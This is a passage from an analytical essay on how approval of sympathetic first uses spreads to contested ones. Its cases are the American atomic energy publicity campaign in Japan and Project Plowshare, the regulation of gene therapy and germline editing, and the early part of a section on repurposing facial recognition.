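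*The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012) describes the American response. Later in March 1954, an adviser in Washington proposed "a vigorous offensive on the non-war uses of atomic energy" and suggested building a reactor in Japan. American officials then found a partner in Matsutaro Shoriki, owner of the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper and a television network. Shoriki's aide Hidetoshi Shibata recalled in his memoirs telling an American contact that "we can use the good side of nuclear power to smash anti-nuclear sentiment". The wording may not be exact, but the idea matches what American officials were writing in 1954.

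The exhibition that Shoriki's newspaper co-sponsored opened in Tokyo on 1 November 1955 and ran for six weeks. It covered electricity, cancer treatment, food preservation and insect control, and avoided military uses. About 350,000 people came, and each guided tour took at least an hour and a half. The United States Information Agency (1955), which ran American publicity abroad, surveyed visitors before and after their tours. Its Tokyo office reported four results by telegram.

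| Visitors' view | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to benefit personally from atomic energy | about 76% | 87% | about +11 |
| Favour broad atomic research in Japan | 76% | 85% | +9 |
| Think the US has made the greatest strides in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% | +14 |
| Think the US sincerely wants to share its atomic know-how | 41% | 53% | +12 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The office's telegram did not give the number of respondents, but if different visitors answered before and after, even the nine-point rise would have been statistically significant with about 150 people in each group.

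It is much less clear how far the results apply to other people, or how long they lasted. The visitors had chosen to come, 45% of them were students, and only 6% were industrial workers. They gave their second answers on the premises, soon after a long tour, in a survey run by the sponsor, so some may have answered out of politeness. The United States Information Agency also selected these four questions as the key ones, and none was about weapons.

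About three-quarters of visitors already favoured atomic research when they arrived, so there was little room for persuasion. Views of the United States changed slightly more than views of atomic energy. The differences are too small to rely on, but they fit the trade pact experiment, in which people carried over their judgement of the speaker rather than of the subject.

More than three weeks before the exhibition closed, a CIA officer wrote that the agency deserved credit for reversing Japan's attitude to the atom. The officer's memo, *PODAM/Japanese Public Opinion Regarding Atomic Energy* (18 November 1955), also describes how the agency had interested Shoriki, code-named PODAM, in peaceful atomic energy and stepped in when he and the exhibition's American organisers did not get on.

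Kuznick reports that an American survey in April 1956 found that 60% of Japanese people thought nuclear energy would prove "more of a curse than a boon to mankind". Only 25% thought the United States was making sincere efforts at nuclear disarmament. These figures contradict the claim that the campaign had already reversed the country's attitude. They are consistent with the Tokyo results, which came from different questions. People could look forward to better medicine and plentiful electricity while thinking that nuclear energy, including the bomb, would do mankind more harm than good.

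Opinion seems to have changed more over the next two years. Kuznick cites a classified report on the campaign, according to which 70% of Japanese people equated "atom" with "harmful" in 1956 and 30% did in 1958. This large fall is some evidence that the campaign worked, but exhibition visitors can account for only a small part of it. About 2.5 million of Japan's roughly 90 million people attended the exhibitions. Even if every visitor had changed their mind, that would explain only three to five points of the 40-point fall, depending on how many were adults.

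Newspapers and television reached many more people. The *Yomiuri* and other papers ran almost daily articles about atomic trains, planes and space travel, so the publicity as a whole could have had a large effect. However, there are other explanations. Some of the fear would probably have faded anyway, because the *Lucky Dragon* had made 1954 an unusually frightening year. Japan was also short of fuel, and many people wanted it to become a modern industrial country. The American campaign ran worldwide, so there is no obvious comparison country that had Japan's circumstances but not the publicity.

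### Reactors without the bomb

Nuclear power gained wide acceptance in Japan, but nuclear weapons did not. Parliament passed a basic law on atomic energy in December 1955, and the country soon bought its first commercial reactor from Britain. By early 2011 it had 54 working reactors, which supplied about 30% of its electricity. Japan also adopted a policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, producing them or allowing them into the country, and the movement against them continued.

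The two attitudes existed side by side even in Hiroshima. The exhibition opened in May 1956 in the museum that commemorates the bombing. The city removed more than 2,000 items to make room for it, which alarmed residents and anti-bomb activists. More than 100,000 people came. A few months later, survivors of the bombings founded Hidankyo, which became their main organisation. According to Zwigenberg, Hidankyo enthusiastically embraced nuclear energy. It also campaigned against nuclear weapons and received the Nobel Peace Prize for that work in 2024.

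Some people treated the bombings as a reason to build reactors. When an American congressman proposed one for Hiroshima in 1955, the city's mayor said that becoming the first nuclear-powered city would comfort the souls of the dead. The physicist Mitsuo Taketani argued that the Japanese, as victims of atomic warfare, had the greatest moral right to do atomic research. Both arguments contrast reactors with bombs. The local branch of the main anti-bomb organisation opposed the Hiroshima reactor, worrying above all that it might serve military purposes or become a target in a war.

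American officials wanted people to see the same contrast. In December 1954 they considered showing the exhibition in Hiroshima, but decided against it for the time being because people might identify it with the bomb, which would defeat its purpose. Zwigenberg interprets that purpose as separating nuclear energy from the bomb in people's minds.

This is at odds with Possony's original advice. Approval of cancer treatment can make the bomb more acceptable only if people see both as products of one technology. But the exhibition was easier to like if people saw peaceful and military uses as opposites, and then liking it gave them no reason to object less to the bomb. The campaign could probably make either the bomb or peaceful uses more acceptable, but not both by much. Japan's later history suggests that it mainly made reactors more acceptable.

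The campaign may have helped the expansion of nuclear weapons even if it did not make them more popular. Barletta cites figures showing that the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to about 18,700 in 1960, and he thinks officials designed Atoms for Peace partly to divert attention from this build-up. He also cites research that gives the programme a key role in persuading Congress to relax the 1946 atomic energy law so that the United States could provide nuclear weapons to its NATO allies. The build-up might well have happened anyway, since Eisenhower wanted nuclear weapons to replace more expensive conventional forces.

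Under the programme, the United States signed 22 agreements between 1954 and 1958 to provide other countries with information, training and help obtaining equipment, and it contributed $350,000 towards each research reactor. Barletta finds that in about two dozen countries this support created new agencies and domestic groups with an interest in nuclear technology. Like the parents in Volokh's voucher example, these groups had a reason to press for more.

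Nuclear weapons grew in number and spread to more countries, but the taboo against using them, which Eisenhower and Dulles had wanted to destroy, outlasted both men. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### Peaceful explosions

In June 1958 Strauss, who had opposed exporting isotopes eleven years earlier and now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, announced Project Plowshare. The project would test whether nuclear explosions could do useful work, such as digging harbours and canals or releasing natural gas from rock. Plowshare's devices were nuclear explosives, so they were much closer to bombs than cancer treatments were, which shared little with a bomb beyond some physics. If approval carries over between uses that people connect, it should have done so with Plowshare.

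There is good evidence that some promoters hoped for this. Kuznick quotes Strauss as admitting that Plowshare was meant to create a climate of world opinion "more favorable to weapons development and tests". This quotation, like Possony's earlier advice, comes through historians and not directly from the original document. Victor Gilinsky gives a first-hand account in *More on nuclear treaties* (2024). In 1964, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory briefed him and other young scientists on Plowshare. According to Gilinsky, the director confided that its real purpose was to make the public more comfortable with nuclear explosives, so that a president could more easily use them in a war.

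Gilinsky published this recollection sixty years after the event, and one director's opinion is not enough to establish why the government paid for the project. According to Barletta, the Livermore scientists who developed the idea, led by Edward Teller, had a slightly different motive. They wanted to prevent an international ban on weapons tests, and useful explosions gave them a reason to continue testing. All three accounts connect Plowshare with weapons, but only Strauss's and Gilinsky's require a change in public feeling. Teller's group could have achieved its aim just by giving negotiators a difficult exception to argue about.

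The history in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* by Hannah Pell (2023) suggests that Plowshare did not achieve its goals, at least with the American public, although Kuznick writes that it did. Between 1961 and 1973 the project detonated 35 explosives in 27 tests. The first test, in New Mexico, vented radiation into the atmosphere in front of several hundred people, including guests from 13 nations. In Alaska, Inupiat villagers organised against a plan to blast out a harbour about 48 kilometres from their homes, and the commission never carried it out.

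Three later tests were meant to increase natural gas production. They cost more than $80 million, and the companies never sold any of the gas, because it contained radioactive material. In 1976 a government energy official said that public acceptance of the technique had "never been favorable" and was by then "downright hostile".

Plowshare also did not prevent the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal for both weapons and Plowshare.

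The idea of a peaceful explosion had more influence on international law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring nuclear explosives of any kind. Gilinsky explains that these countries feared missing out on an important technology and insisted on a guarantee that they would share in its benefits. That guarantee became Article V, which has had almost no practical effect because the United States came to treat every nuclear explosive as a weapon.

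In May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device and described the test as peaceful. Barletta compares India with Australia, Brazil and South Africa, where officials also used the idea of peaceful explosions to argue for developing what amounted to atomic weapons. He argues that the idea was useful because it was ambiguous. People who wanted a bomb and people who opposed one could support the same research while disagreeing about its purpose, and neither group had to change its opinion of nuclear weapons.

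India's test also depended on equipment from the era of the peaceful atom. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Peaceful uses made the test easier technically and easier to defend, but there is no sign that they made bombs more popular. India might have gone ahead without the label. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, which gave India's government a separate, strong motive.

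### Medical radiation and nuclear power

Doctors had been using X-rays for about sixty years when the first nuclear power stations opened. If a sympathetic medical use made people comfortable with radiation in general, nuclear power should have benefited. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how different groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest and X-rays 22nd, while experts in risk assessment ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

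The groups were small, and members of the League were not typical of the public, but the contrast between medical radiation and nuclear power recurred in later research. Slovic attributed it partly to differences in perceived benefit and trust. Patients can see what an X-ray is for and usually trust the doctor who orders it, whereas many people saw less benefit in nuclear power and distrusted those who ran it. The affect heuristic helps to explain why people judge each source of radiation separately, because their feelings attach to the hospital or the power station rather than to the underlying physics.

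Stigma may also have spread in the opposite direction, towards the medical use. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves to detect hydrogen nuclei, and exposes patients to no ionising radiation. It was originally called nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, but radiologists dropped "nuclear" in the early 1980s, partly because they feared the word would alarm patients.

They also had a professional motive, since the shorter name helped to distinguish MRI from nuclear medicine, a neighbouring specialty that might have claimed the machines. The renaming shows what doctors expected patients to feel, but not how many patients would have refused a scan. Nuclear medicine kept its name, and tens of millions of people a year still undergo its procedures, which, unlike MRI, involve radioactive material.

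More recent polls suggest that fear of nuclear power is less fixed than it looked when Slovic was writing. Gallup found that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2025, up from 44% in 2016. The Pew Research Center found that support for building more nuclear power stations rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. In Japan most people opposed restarting reactors for years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but in February 2023 an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found 51% in favour.

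Hospitals routinely used radiation throughout the decades when nuclear power was unpopular, so medical use is a poor explanation for the recent rise in support for it. Concern about energy supplies is a more likely explanation, especially in Japan, where opinion changed after Russia invaded Ukraine and fuel prices jumped.

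## Gene therapy and the rules written around severe disease

The nuclear campaign was mainly an attempt to change attitudes. Gene therapy is a better test of legal precedent and of pressure from beneficiaries, because American regulators left a detailed record of what they allowed and for whom. Nearly all the early patients had severe diseases, and many were children.

Most gene therapies give cells a working copy of a gene they lack. The carrier, called a vector, is usually a virus altered so it no longer causes disease. Doctors either put the vector into the body or take cells out, add the gene in a laboratory and return them. Gene editing, a newer method, changes a patient's existing DNA. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme to the sequence that needs changing. Somatic treatment affects only the patient, whereas germline changes (in eggs, sperm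 or embryos) can pass to later generations.

### Why the first trial treated ADA deficiency

In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, gave genetically modified cells to two patients with beta thalassaemia, an inherited disorder of haemoglobin. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. Cline did not have his university's approval, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) censured him. Ten years later, NIH doctors began the first authorised gene therapy trial. They chose a different disease, adenosine deaminase (ADA) deficiency, and their first patient was four-year-old Ashanthi DeSilva.

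Children with this condition lack a working enzyme that clears certain toxic chemicals. The chemicals kill T cells, which direct the immune system's response to infection, and most of the children eventually die of an infection.

yourgenome's *Treating the bubble babies* lists several technical advantages of ADA deficiency as a target for gene therapy. A single small gene was at fault. Enzyme levels vary widely among healthy people, so doctors did not need to control the new gene's activity precisely. White blood cells are also easy to remove, grow and return. Haemoglobin disorders were harder to treat because red blood cells need carefully balanced amounts of haemoglobin's components. Children with thalassaemia are surely as sympathetic as children with ADA deficiency, so the switch from haemoglobin disorders to ADA deficiency suggests that feasibility mattered more than sympathy.

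There were also ethical reasons, since untested treatments are easier to justify when the patient will probably die without them. Ashanthi had no matching bone marrow donor, and her health was declining despite regular injections of replacement enzyme. She could continue the injections during the trial in case the gene therapy failed.

The public already knew about this kind of illness from David Vetter, a Texan boy with a related immune disorder whom the media called "the boy in the plastic bubble". He had lived in a sterile enclosure until shortly before his death in 1984. His fame made the purpose of the trial easy to explain. But the scientific and ethical reasons were enough to justify choosing this disease, so the choice is not good evidence that anyone was trying to win public support.

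The early results looked impressive. According to NHGRI's *Results From First Human Gene Therapy Clinical Trial* (1995), an announcement by the NIH's genome research centre, Ashanthi's T-cell count rose to normal within six months. After spending much of her life isolated at home, she began to attend school regularly. The second patient, an older girl, also clearly improved, although only about 1% of her T cells had taken up the new gene, which suggests that something else was helping her.

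Both girls were still taking the replacement enzyme, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two treatments. By 1995 the girls had halved their doses and stayed well, whereas patients who took only the enzyme usually got worse after such a cut. This suggests the gene therapy did some good. But Michael Blaese, who led the study, was not ready to risk stopping the injections altogether. When doctors briefly stopped Ashanthi's injections, her symptoms quickly returned, according to yourgenome.

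The enzyme may also have made the gene therapy less effective. Corrected cells normally outlive uncorrected ones, but the injections removed this advantage by clearing the toxins for both, as *Gene therapy on the move* explains. Italian doctors later withheld the enzyme and used mild chemotherapy to make room for corrected stem cells. *Advances of gene therapy for primary immunodeficiencies* reports that most of their ten patients regained a working immune system and stayed off the enzyme long-term.

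Ashanthi became an advocate for gene therapy, and in 2018 she credited it with saving her life. The trial could not establish whether she was right. Volokh's warning about misplaced credit seems to apply to medical trials too.

### A committee to review each trial

The NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974 to advise on genetic engineering in laboratories. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) recounts that the committee agreed in 1984 to review gene therapy trials as well. A working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists, lawyers and policy experts would examine each proposal, and the full committee would then advise the NIH's director. The reviews took place in public. Several congressional leaders wanted a new regulator for human genetics, and the committee's offer to do the job forestalled one.

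In the first experiment the committee approved, the cancer researcher Steven Rosenberg planned to add a marker gene to immune cells so that he could track them in patients with advanced melanoma. The gene was not meant to treat the patients. In his memoir *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, Rosenberg recalls that the NIH's director refused to act on a split vote in 1988 and asked for unanimity. After receiving more data, the committee voted 13–0, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued over the review process. Many disabled people came to the committee's next meeting to support him, and he warned of a world in which disabled people, minorities and workers "will be genetically engineered". The NIH settled the lawsuit, and Rosenberg began the experiment with his first patient in May 1989.

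The people a technology is meant to help don't necessarily lobby for it. Gene therapy promised to help disabled people, among others, but some disabled people thought it threatened them.

Approvals grew quickly after the ADA trial. By the end of 1995 the committee had approved more than 100 protocols, and cancer was the most common target. Precedent explains this growth better than clinical results do, because in December 1995 an NIH panel concluded that no trial had definitively shown that gene therapy helped patients. However, people with incurable cancer would have had a strong claim to experimental treatment even without that precedent.

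The NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, then reduced the committee's role. From 1996 researchers could submit their plans to the FDA in confidence, and the committee publicly discussed only the novel ones.

### A death in Philadelphia and leukaemia in Paris

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, which lets ammonia build up in the blood, and controlled it with diet and drugs. The severe form often kills newborn boys, and the researchers hoped eventually to treat them. But the bioethicist Arthur Caplan had advised that parents of dying babies could not give free consent, so the trial recruited adults with milder disease. Four days after his infusion, Gelsinger died of a massive immune reaction to the vector.

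Researchers ran the trial to help dying babies, but it put at risk a participant who was fairly well and did not expect to benefit. FDA investigators found that the participant's ammonia level had been above the trial's limit and that the researchers had not properly reported side effects in earlier patients. In January 2000 the FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and two months later the FDA and NIH announced closer monitoring of such trials nationwide.

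In Paris, Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo were treating baby boys with another fatal immune disorder. In 2000 they reported what many considered gene therapy's first clear success. Two years later one of the boys developed leukaemia, because the vector had inserted itself near a gene that can cause cancer. Three more later developed leukaemia in the same way, and one of the four died.

The FDA suspended about 30 American trials that used similar methods. In early 2003 its advisers recommended that gene therapy for this disease continue only in children who had no good alternative, such as a transplant. This narrowed permission to the patients in greatest need, an example of what Marx calls "constriction". The severity of the disease, which had justified the first trials, now justified continuing them for some children despite a known risk of cancer.

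The rules loosened again as experience accumulated. The NIH asked a committee chaired by the lawyer Lawrence Gostin to examine whether special review was needed. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (2026), by Finch and Gostin, describes what followed. From 2016 the RAC mainly reviewed trials with an unknown risk, a delivery method whose toxicity was poorly understood, or animal data of unknown value. Only about 1% of protocols qualified. The NIH ended these reviews in 2019 and created a panel to discuss new biotechnologies more generally. The government closed that panel in 2025.

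This loosening fits the pathway in which regulators rely on an operating record. It required experience with many similar trials, not more sympathy for patients. However, the RAC had also let people argue in public about whether a use was right as well as safe. The FDA reviews trial applications in private and has no mandate to settle questions of values.

### From fatal disease to a treatment for one baby

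The ADA trial involved a disease that usually killed children. In December 2017 the FDA approved Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness, which is disabling but not fatal, and in 2026 it approved a gene therapy for hearing loss. Gene therapy had become acceptable for a wider range of conditions. Safer vectors are probably the main reason, since a treatment with fewer risks is easier to justify for a less severe disease.

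In December 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, the first medicine made with CRISPR in the United States, weeks after Britain approved it. It treats sickle-cell disease, which deforms red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to produce fetal haemoglobin, and return them after strong chemotherapy. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe attack.

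The approval covered patients aged 12 and over with recurrent attacks. It turned CRISPR from an experimental treatment into one that hospitals could buy, at a list price of $2.2 million. Most Americans with sickle-cell disease now survive into adulthood, so the disease is less immediately fatal than ADA deficiency. The FDA based its decision on strong trial results, so we need not suppose that the sympathetic patients of 1990 had made it more lenient.

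Pressure from beneficiaries probably mattered more in the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them in early adulthood. In 2023, after parents had campaigned for access, the FDA approved the treatment for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in June 2024 a senior FDA official, Peter Marks, overruled the agency's reviewers and extended approval to most patients aged four or older. He cited improvements on the trial's secondary measures, so lobbying is not the only possible explanation. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and that November the FDA limited the drug to patients who could walk.

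KJ Muldoon's case also extended permission to medicines designed for one person. He was born in August 2024 with a severe disorder that, like Gelsinger's, lets ammonia build up in the blood. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation in about six months. By then he was on a liver transplant list, and the FDA cleared the plan after a week's review, according to OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026). He received the first of three doses in February 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, but his doctors did not call him cured.

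In November 2025 Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then two of the FDA's leaders, proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for similar treatments. A developer would identify the genetic fault that causes a disease, make a product that acts on it, and confirm that the product had changed its target. The developer would also need to know how the disease normally progresses, so that a patient's improvement could count as evidence without an untreated control group. Results from several patients, each given a slightly different version of the treatment, could together support approval.

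The FDA published draft guidance for individualized therapies in February 2026. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Guidance on “Plausible Mechanism Framework”* (2026) says that it applies to severely debilitating or life-threatening conditions and would let developers add treatments for further mutations after a first approval. The draft does not create a new route to approval. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* notes that developers must still meet the existing legal standards.

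Two more drafts have followed. The first, in June, covered the reuse of earlier safety and manufacturing data for somatic editing. The second, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), came in October and covered applications for approval and managing products after approval. Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* that the October draft provides a framework for treating different subsets of patients with the same disease. None of the guidance is binding. The February framework was still a draft in July, and comments on the October draft closed on 27 November.

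There is already pressure to apply the approach more widely. Makary and Prasad's article suggested that it might one day cover diseases that are not rare, according to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026). RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance* reports that companies have asked the FDA to extend the June draft to other cell and gene therapies. The start-up Aurora is building its business on the new framework and would benefit if it were broad.

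KJ's case gave officials a persuasive example, but they might have moved in this direction without him. Doctors in Boston treated a girl named Mila Makovec with a drug designed for her alone in 2018, and the FDA issued draft guidance on similar drugs in 2021. KJ's treatment is therefore better evidence that a precedent can speed up a change than that it can start one.

### The line at inheritance

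All these permissions are for somatic treatment. The line between somatic and germline changes became NIH policy in 1985, five years before the ADA trial. Walters and colleagues trace the wording to a lunch break on 1 April, when three members of the RAC's working group drafted a paragraph. It began by saying that a distinction "is usually drawn" between the two. After lunch another member, W. French Anderson, who later helped to lead the ADA trial, proposed changing this to "should be drawn".

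The final text said that the committee would not "at present" consider proposals for germline changes. This wording stayed in the NIH's guidelines nearly unchanged until 2019. According to Walters and colleagues, the working group wanted to create a safe haven for somatic research. Somatic use was therefore easier to accept partly because its supporters had promised not to pursue the more contested germline use.

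This promise gave gene therapy's supporters a reason to defend the line. In 2015 a group that included the chairman of an industry association argued in *Nature* against editing the human germline, partly because a public outcry could damage somatic research. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using heritable editing. Unlike the parents in Volokh's voucher example, these beneficiaries feared that wider permission would endanger the work they were already allowed to do.

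The formal rules have become stricter as somatic therapy has advanced. The RAC's paragraph did not bind privately funded researchers. But since 2016, a clause in the laws that fund the FDA has barred the agency from considering any trial that would create heritable changes, which amounts to a ban. Elsewhere, *Disease Resistance and the Definition of Genetic Enhancement* counts more than 40 jurisdictions with regulations on germline modification, most of which prohibit it in some form.

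### What the public thought before and after

If successful somatic treatment made people more willing to accept heritable changes, approval of them should have risen after 1990. A 1986 survey by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, provides a baseline. In that survey, 83% of Americans approved of changing human cells to cure a usually fatal genetic disease, and 84% approved of doing so to stop children from inheriting one. For improving the intelligence that children would inherit, 44% approved.

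In a spring 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said that changing a baby's genetic characteristics was appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, and 60% said the same for reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only 19% considered it appropriate for making a baby more intelligent. The questions differ too much from those asked in 1986 to prove that approval fell, but there is no sign that nearly thirty years of somatic trials raised it.

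In 2017, Dietram Scheufele and colleagues published a survey of 1,600 Americans that treated the purpose of gene editing separately from whether the edits would be inherited. The table gives the share who found each use acceptable.

| | Treatment | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Somatic | 64% | 39% |
| Germline | 65% | 26% |

Respondents supported treatment almost equally whether or not the changes were heritable, which agrees with the Swiss survey. They were less supportive of enhancement when the changes were heritable, so some respondents cared about inheritance when they doubted the purpose.

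This approval is not firm. In Pew's 2018 survey, 65% thought developing the technique would go too far if it meant testing on human embryos, which it almost certainly would. When Pew asked in late 2021 whether widespread editing to reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good or bad for society, 30% said good, 30% said bad and 39% were unsure.

Even so, US law has long restricted heritable treatment more tightly than the public would, and public approval has not quickly led to permission. One obvious reason is safety, because a mistake in an embryo could affect every cell of a person who never agreed to the risk. Another is conflict over embryo research, especially in the United States, where a committed minority in Congress can keep a clause in a spending bill.

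### He Jiankui and the argument over a weakened barrier

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and the edit was meant to disable a gene called *CCR5* so that the girls would resist infection. His stated purpose was sympathetic, but clinics could already prevent transmission from the father by washing his sperm. In *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, Caplan (2019) described a "torrent of almost universal criticism". A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

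Americans apparently condemned He's experiment without turning against the medical purpose he had claimed for it. In a December 2018 AP-NORC poll, 71% favoured editing embryos to prevent an incurable or fatal disease, and about the same proportion opposed editing them to change intelligence or appearance.

Some scientific leaders also judged the experiment separately from its purpose. The organisers of an international summit in Hong Kong that same week considered germline trials too risky "at this time". They added that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In 2020 a commission of the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society outlined one. It would begin with serious single-gene diseases, in couples who otherwise had little or no chance of having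 an unaffected child.

The sociologist John Evans considers this a sign that the line against germline editing has already given way. *The slippery slope of the human gene editing debate* (2020) places somatic therapy at the top of a slope and a society of genetically designed people at the bottom. Evans thinks people accepted somatic therapy partly because they trusted that line to hold. He argues that the limits further down the slope are only "speed bumps". A safety requirement, for example, would allow any modification once it became safe. Restricting editing to "health" purposes could allow almost anything, because the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social wellbeing.

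Evans develops the argument in *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* (2021). In *Are we ready?*, Ricks (2021) quotes Evans's claim that the summit's leaders "implicitly agreed" with He that germline editing could be acceptable in principle. The leaders' statement supports this reading, because a pathway towards trials makes sense only if its designers think some trials might be acceptable.

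It is less clear that familiarity with somatic therapy caused the change, as the slippery-slope account requires. Somatic trials ran for more than twenty years without much movement in the debate. Expert opinion began to shift soon after 2012, when researchers showed how CRISPR could make editing faster and more precise. Ricks quotes Evans himself as saying that germline modification had until then seemed as if it "was always going to be impossible". Nobody gives anything up by accepting a ban on something impossible, so the line may always have been weaker than it appeared.

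Some philosophers have also defended germline editing directly, without relying on precedent. In *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016) argue that preventing disease is a strong reason to pursue it and that the usual objections fail. If arguments like theirs changed experts' minds, those experts were responding to the case for germline editing itself rather than to precedent.

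*Is selecting better than modifying?*, which appeared before Evans's article, challenges the prediction that medical uses will lead to enhancement. For that to happen, traits such as intelligence and charisma would have to be technically possible to edit, something would have to drive people from one use to the next, and laws would have to fail to stop them. Legal limits have held up better than Evans's account might suggest, at least so far. His evidence comes mainly from debate among scientists and bioethicists in the United States and Britain, and a shift in that debate does not amount to public tolerance or permission. The next international summit, in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable.

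### Companies that want to edit embryos

In 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to work on heritable editing. Preventive, led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could safely prevent serious inherited disease. The company said it would not rush into trials. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, also said its aim was to prevent disease. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was more open about its interest in enhancement.

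Preventing disease is the obvious first use of embryo editing on medical grounds, and the polls show that it is also the most popular. But few couples need editing for this purpose, because most people who risk passing on a single-gene disease can have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing adds an option mainly when a couple produces few or no healthy embryos. A company that began with these patients would therefore have a commercial reason to offer editing for more common conditions, such as heart disease, or for traits that are not diseases.

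Gene editing might expand beyond treating severe disease without anyone announcing a change of purpose. *Disease Resistance and the Definition of Genetic Enhancement* asks whether an edit like He Jiankui's counts as prevention or enhancement. A child with a disabled *CCR5* gene would have a resistance to HIV that most healthy people lack, but doctors could still describe the edit as preventing disease. Koops defined function creep to describe this kind of gradual change.

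National laws may not stop such a company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that a US national academies committee warned of "regulatory havens" for patients and providers. One permissive country could set a precedent for embryo editing even if opinion and law elsewhere stayed the same.

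### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has already permitted one narrow kind of heritable change. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors transfer the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child inherits nearly all of its genes from its parents and a few from the donor.

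Parliament approved the technique in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the House of Commons, after families affected by mitochondrial disease campaigned for it. The government said the technique was not genetic modification because it left the nuclear DNA unaltered. Under this definition, ministers could permit a heritable change and still present the ban on genetically modified babies as intact.

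The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics, must license any clinic offering the treatment and approve each patient separately. It can approve a patient only if there is a significant risk of serious mitochondrial disease. By July 2025 the authority had approved 35 patients, and doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births to seven of the women they had treated. All eight babies were healthy at birth, and their faulty mitochondrial DNA was either undetectable or at levels unlikely to cause disease.

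Ten years after the vote, the permission had not widened. Newcastle was still the only centre licensed to offer the treatment, and extending heritable changes to nuclear DNA would have required a new act of Parliament. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sympathetic first use of heritable change soon leads to others. It is weak evidence about the longer term, though, because the first births were recent and the patients who had campaigned for the technique already had what they wanted.

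The British system has had more influence abroad. Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022. Walters and colleagues point out that the 2020 commission also based its proposals for overseeing heritable editing on Britain's arrangements. A permission can therefore stay narrow at home while its rules become a model for a more contested use elsewhere.

In the United States, the clause that Congress aimed at embryo editing also blocks mitochondrial donation. American women with the same diseases as the patients in Newcastle are just as sympathetic, but they cannot have the treatment in their own country.

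## Facial recognition and the reuse of systems bought to find missing children

Police can often use the same facial recognition cameras and software to look for different people just by loading different photographs. This can make facial recognition much easier to repurpose than a gene therapy, which cannot treat another disease until someone develops a new product and a regulator clears it. Facial recognition is therefore a good test of the pathway in which existing equipment makes the next use easier. In Delhi, the obvious case to examine, judges pushed the police to try facial recognition for finding lost children, and the police were soon using it on political crowds.

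### How face matching works

Facial recognition software first finds a face in an image. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Two photographs of the same person usually produce more similar templates than photographs of different people. The software scores how similar two templates are and treats any score above a chosen threshold as a possible match. Raising the threshold flags fewer strangers but misses more of the people the police want to find.

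A phone unlocks by comparing one face with one stored template, while police usually compare each face with everyone on a list. An analyst then picks the most likely match from the candidates, as Tripathi and Jain describe in *Explained*, an article on Delhi's system.

A missing child's template has the same format as a burglar's or a protester's, so the software can stay the same when the list changes. The number of errors will not. If n people walk past a camera, the list contains G faces, and each comparison has a small chance m of wrongly exceeding the threshold, then

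expected false alerts ≈ n × G × m

as long as G × m is well below one. Suppose m is one in ten million and 10,000 people walk past. A list of 100 missing children would produce about 0.1 false alerts, so there would probably be none. A list of 350,000 criminal records, the size that one trade publication reported for Delhi, would produce about 350.

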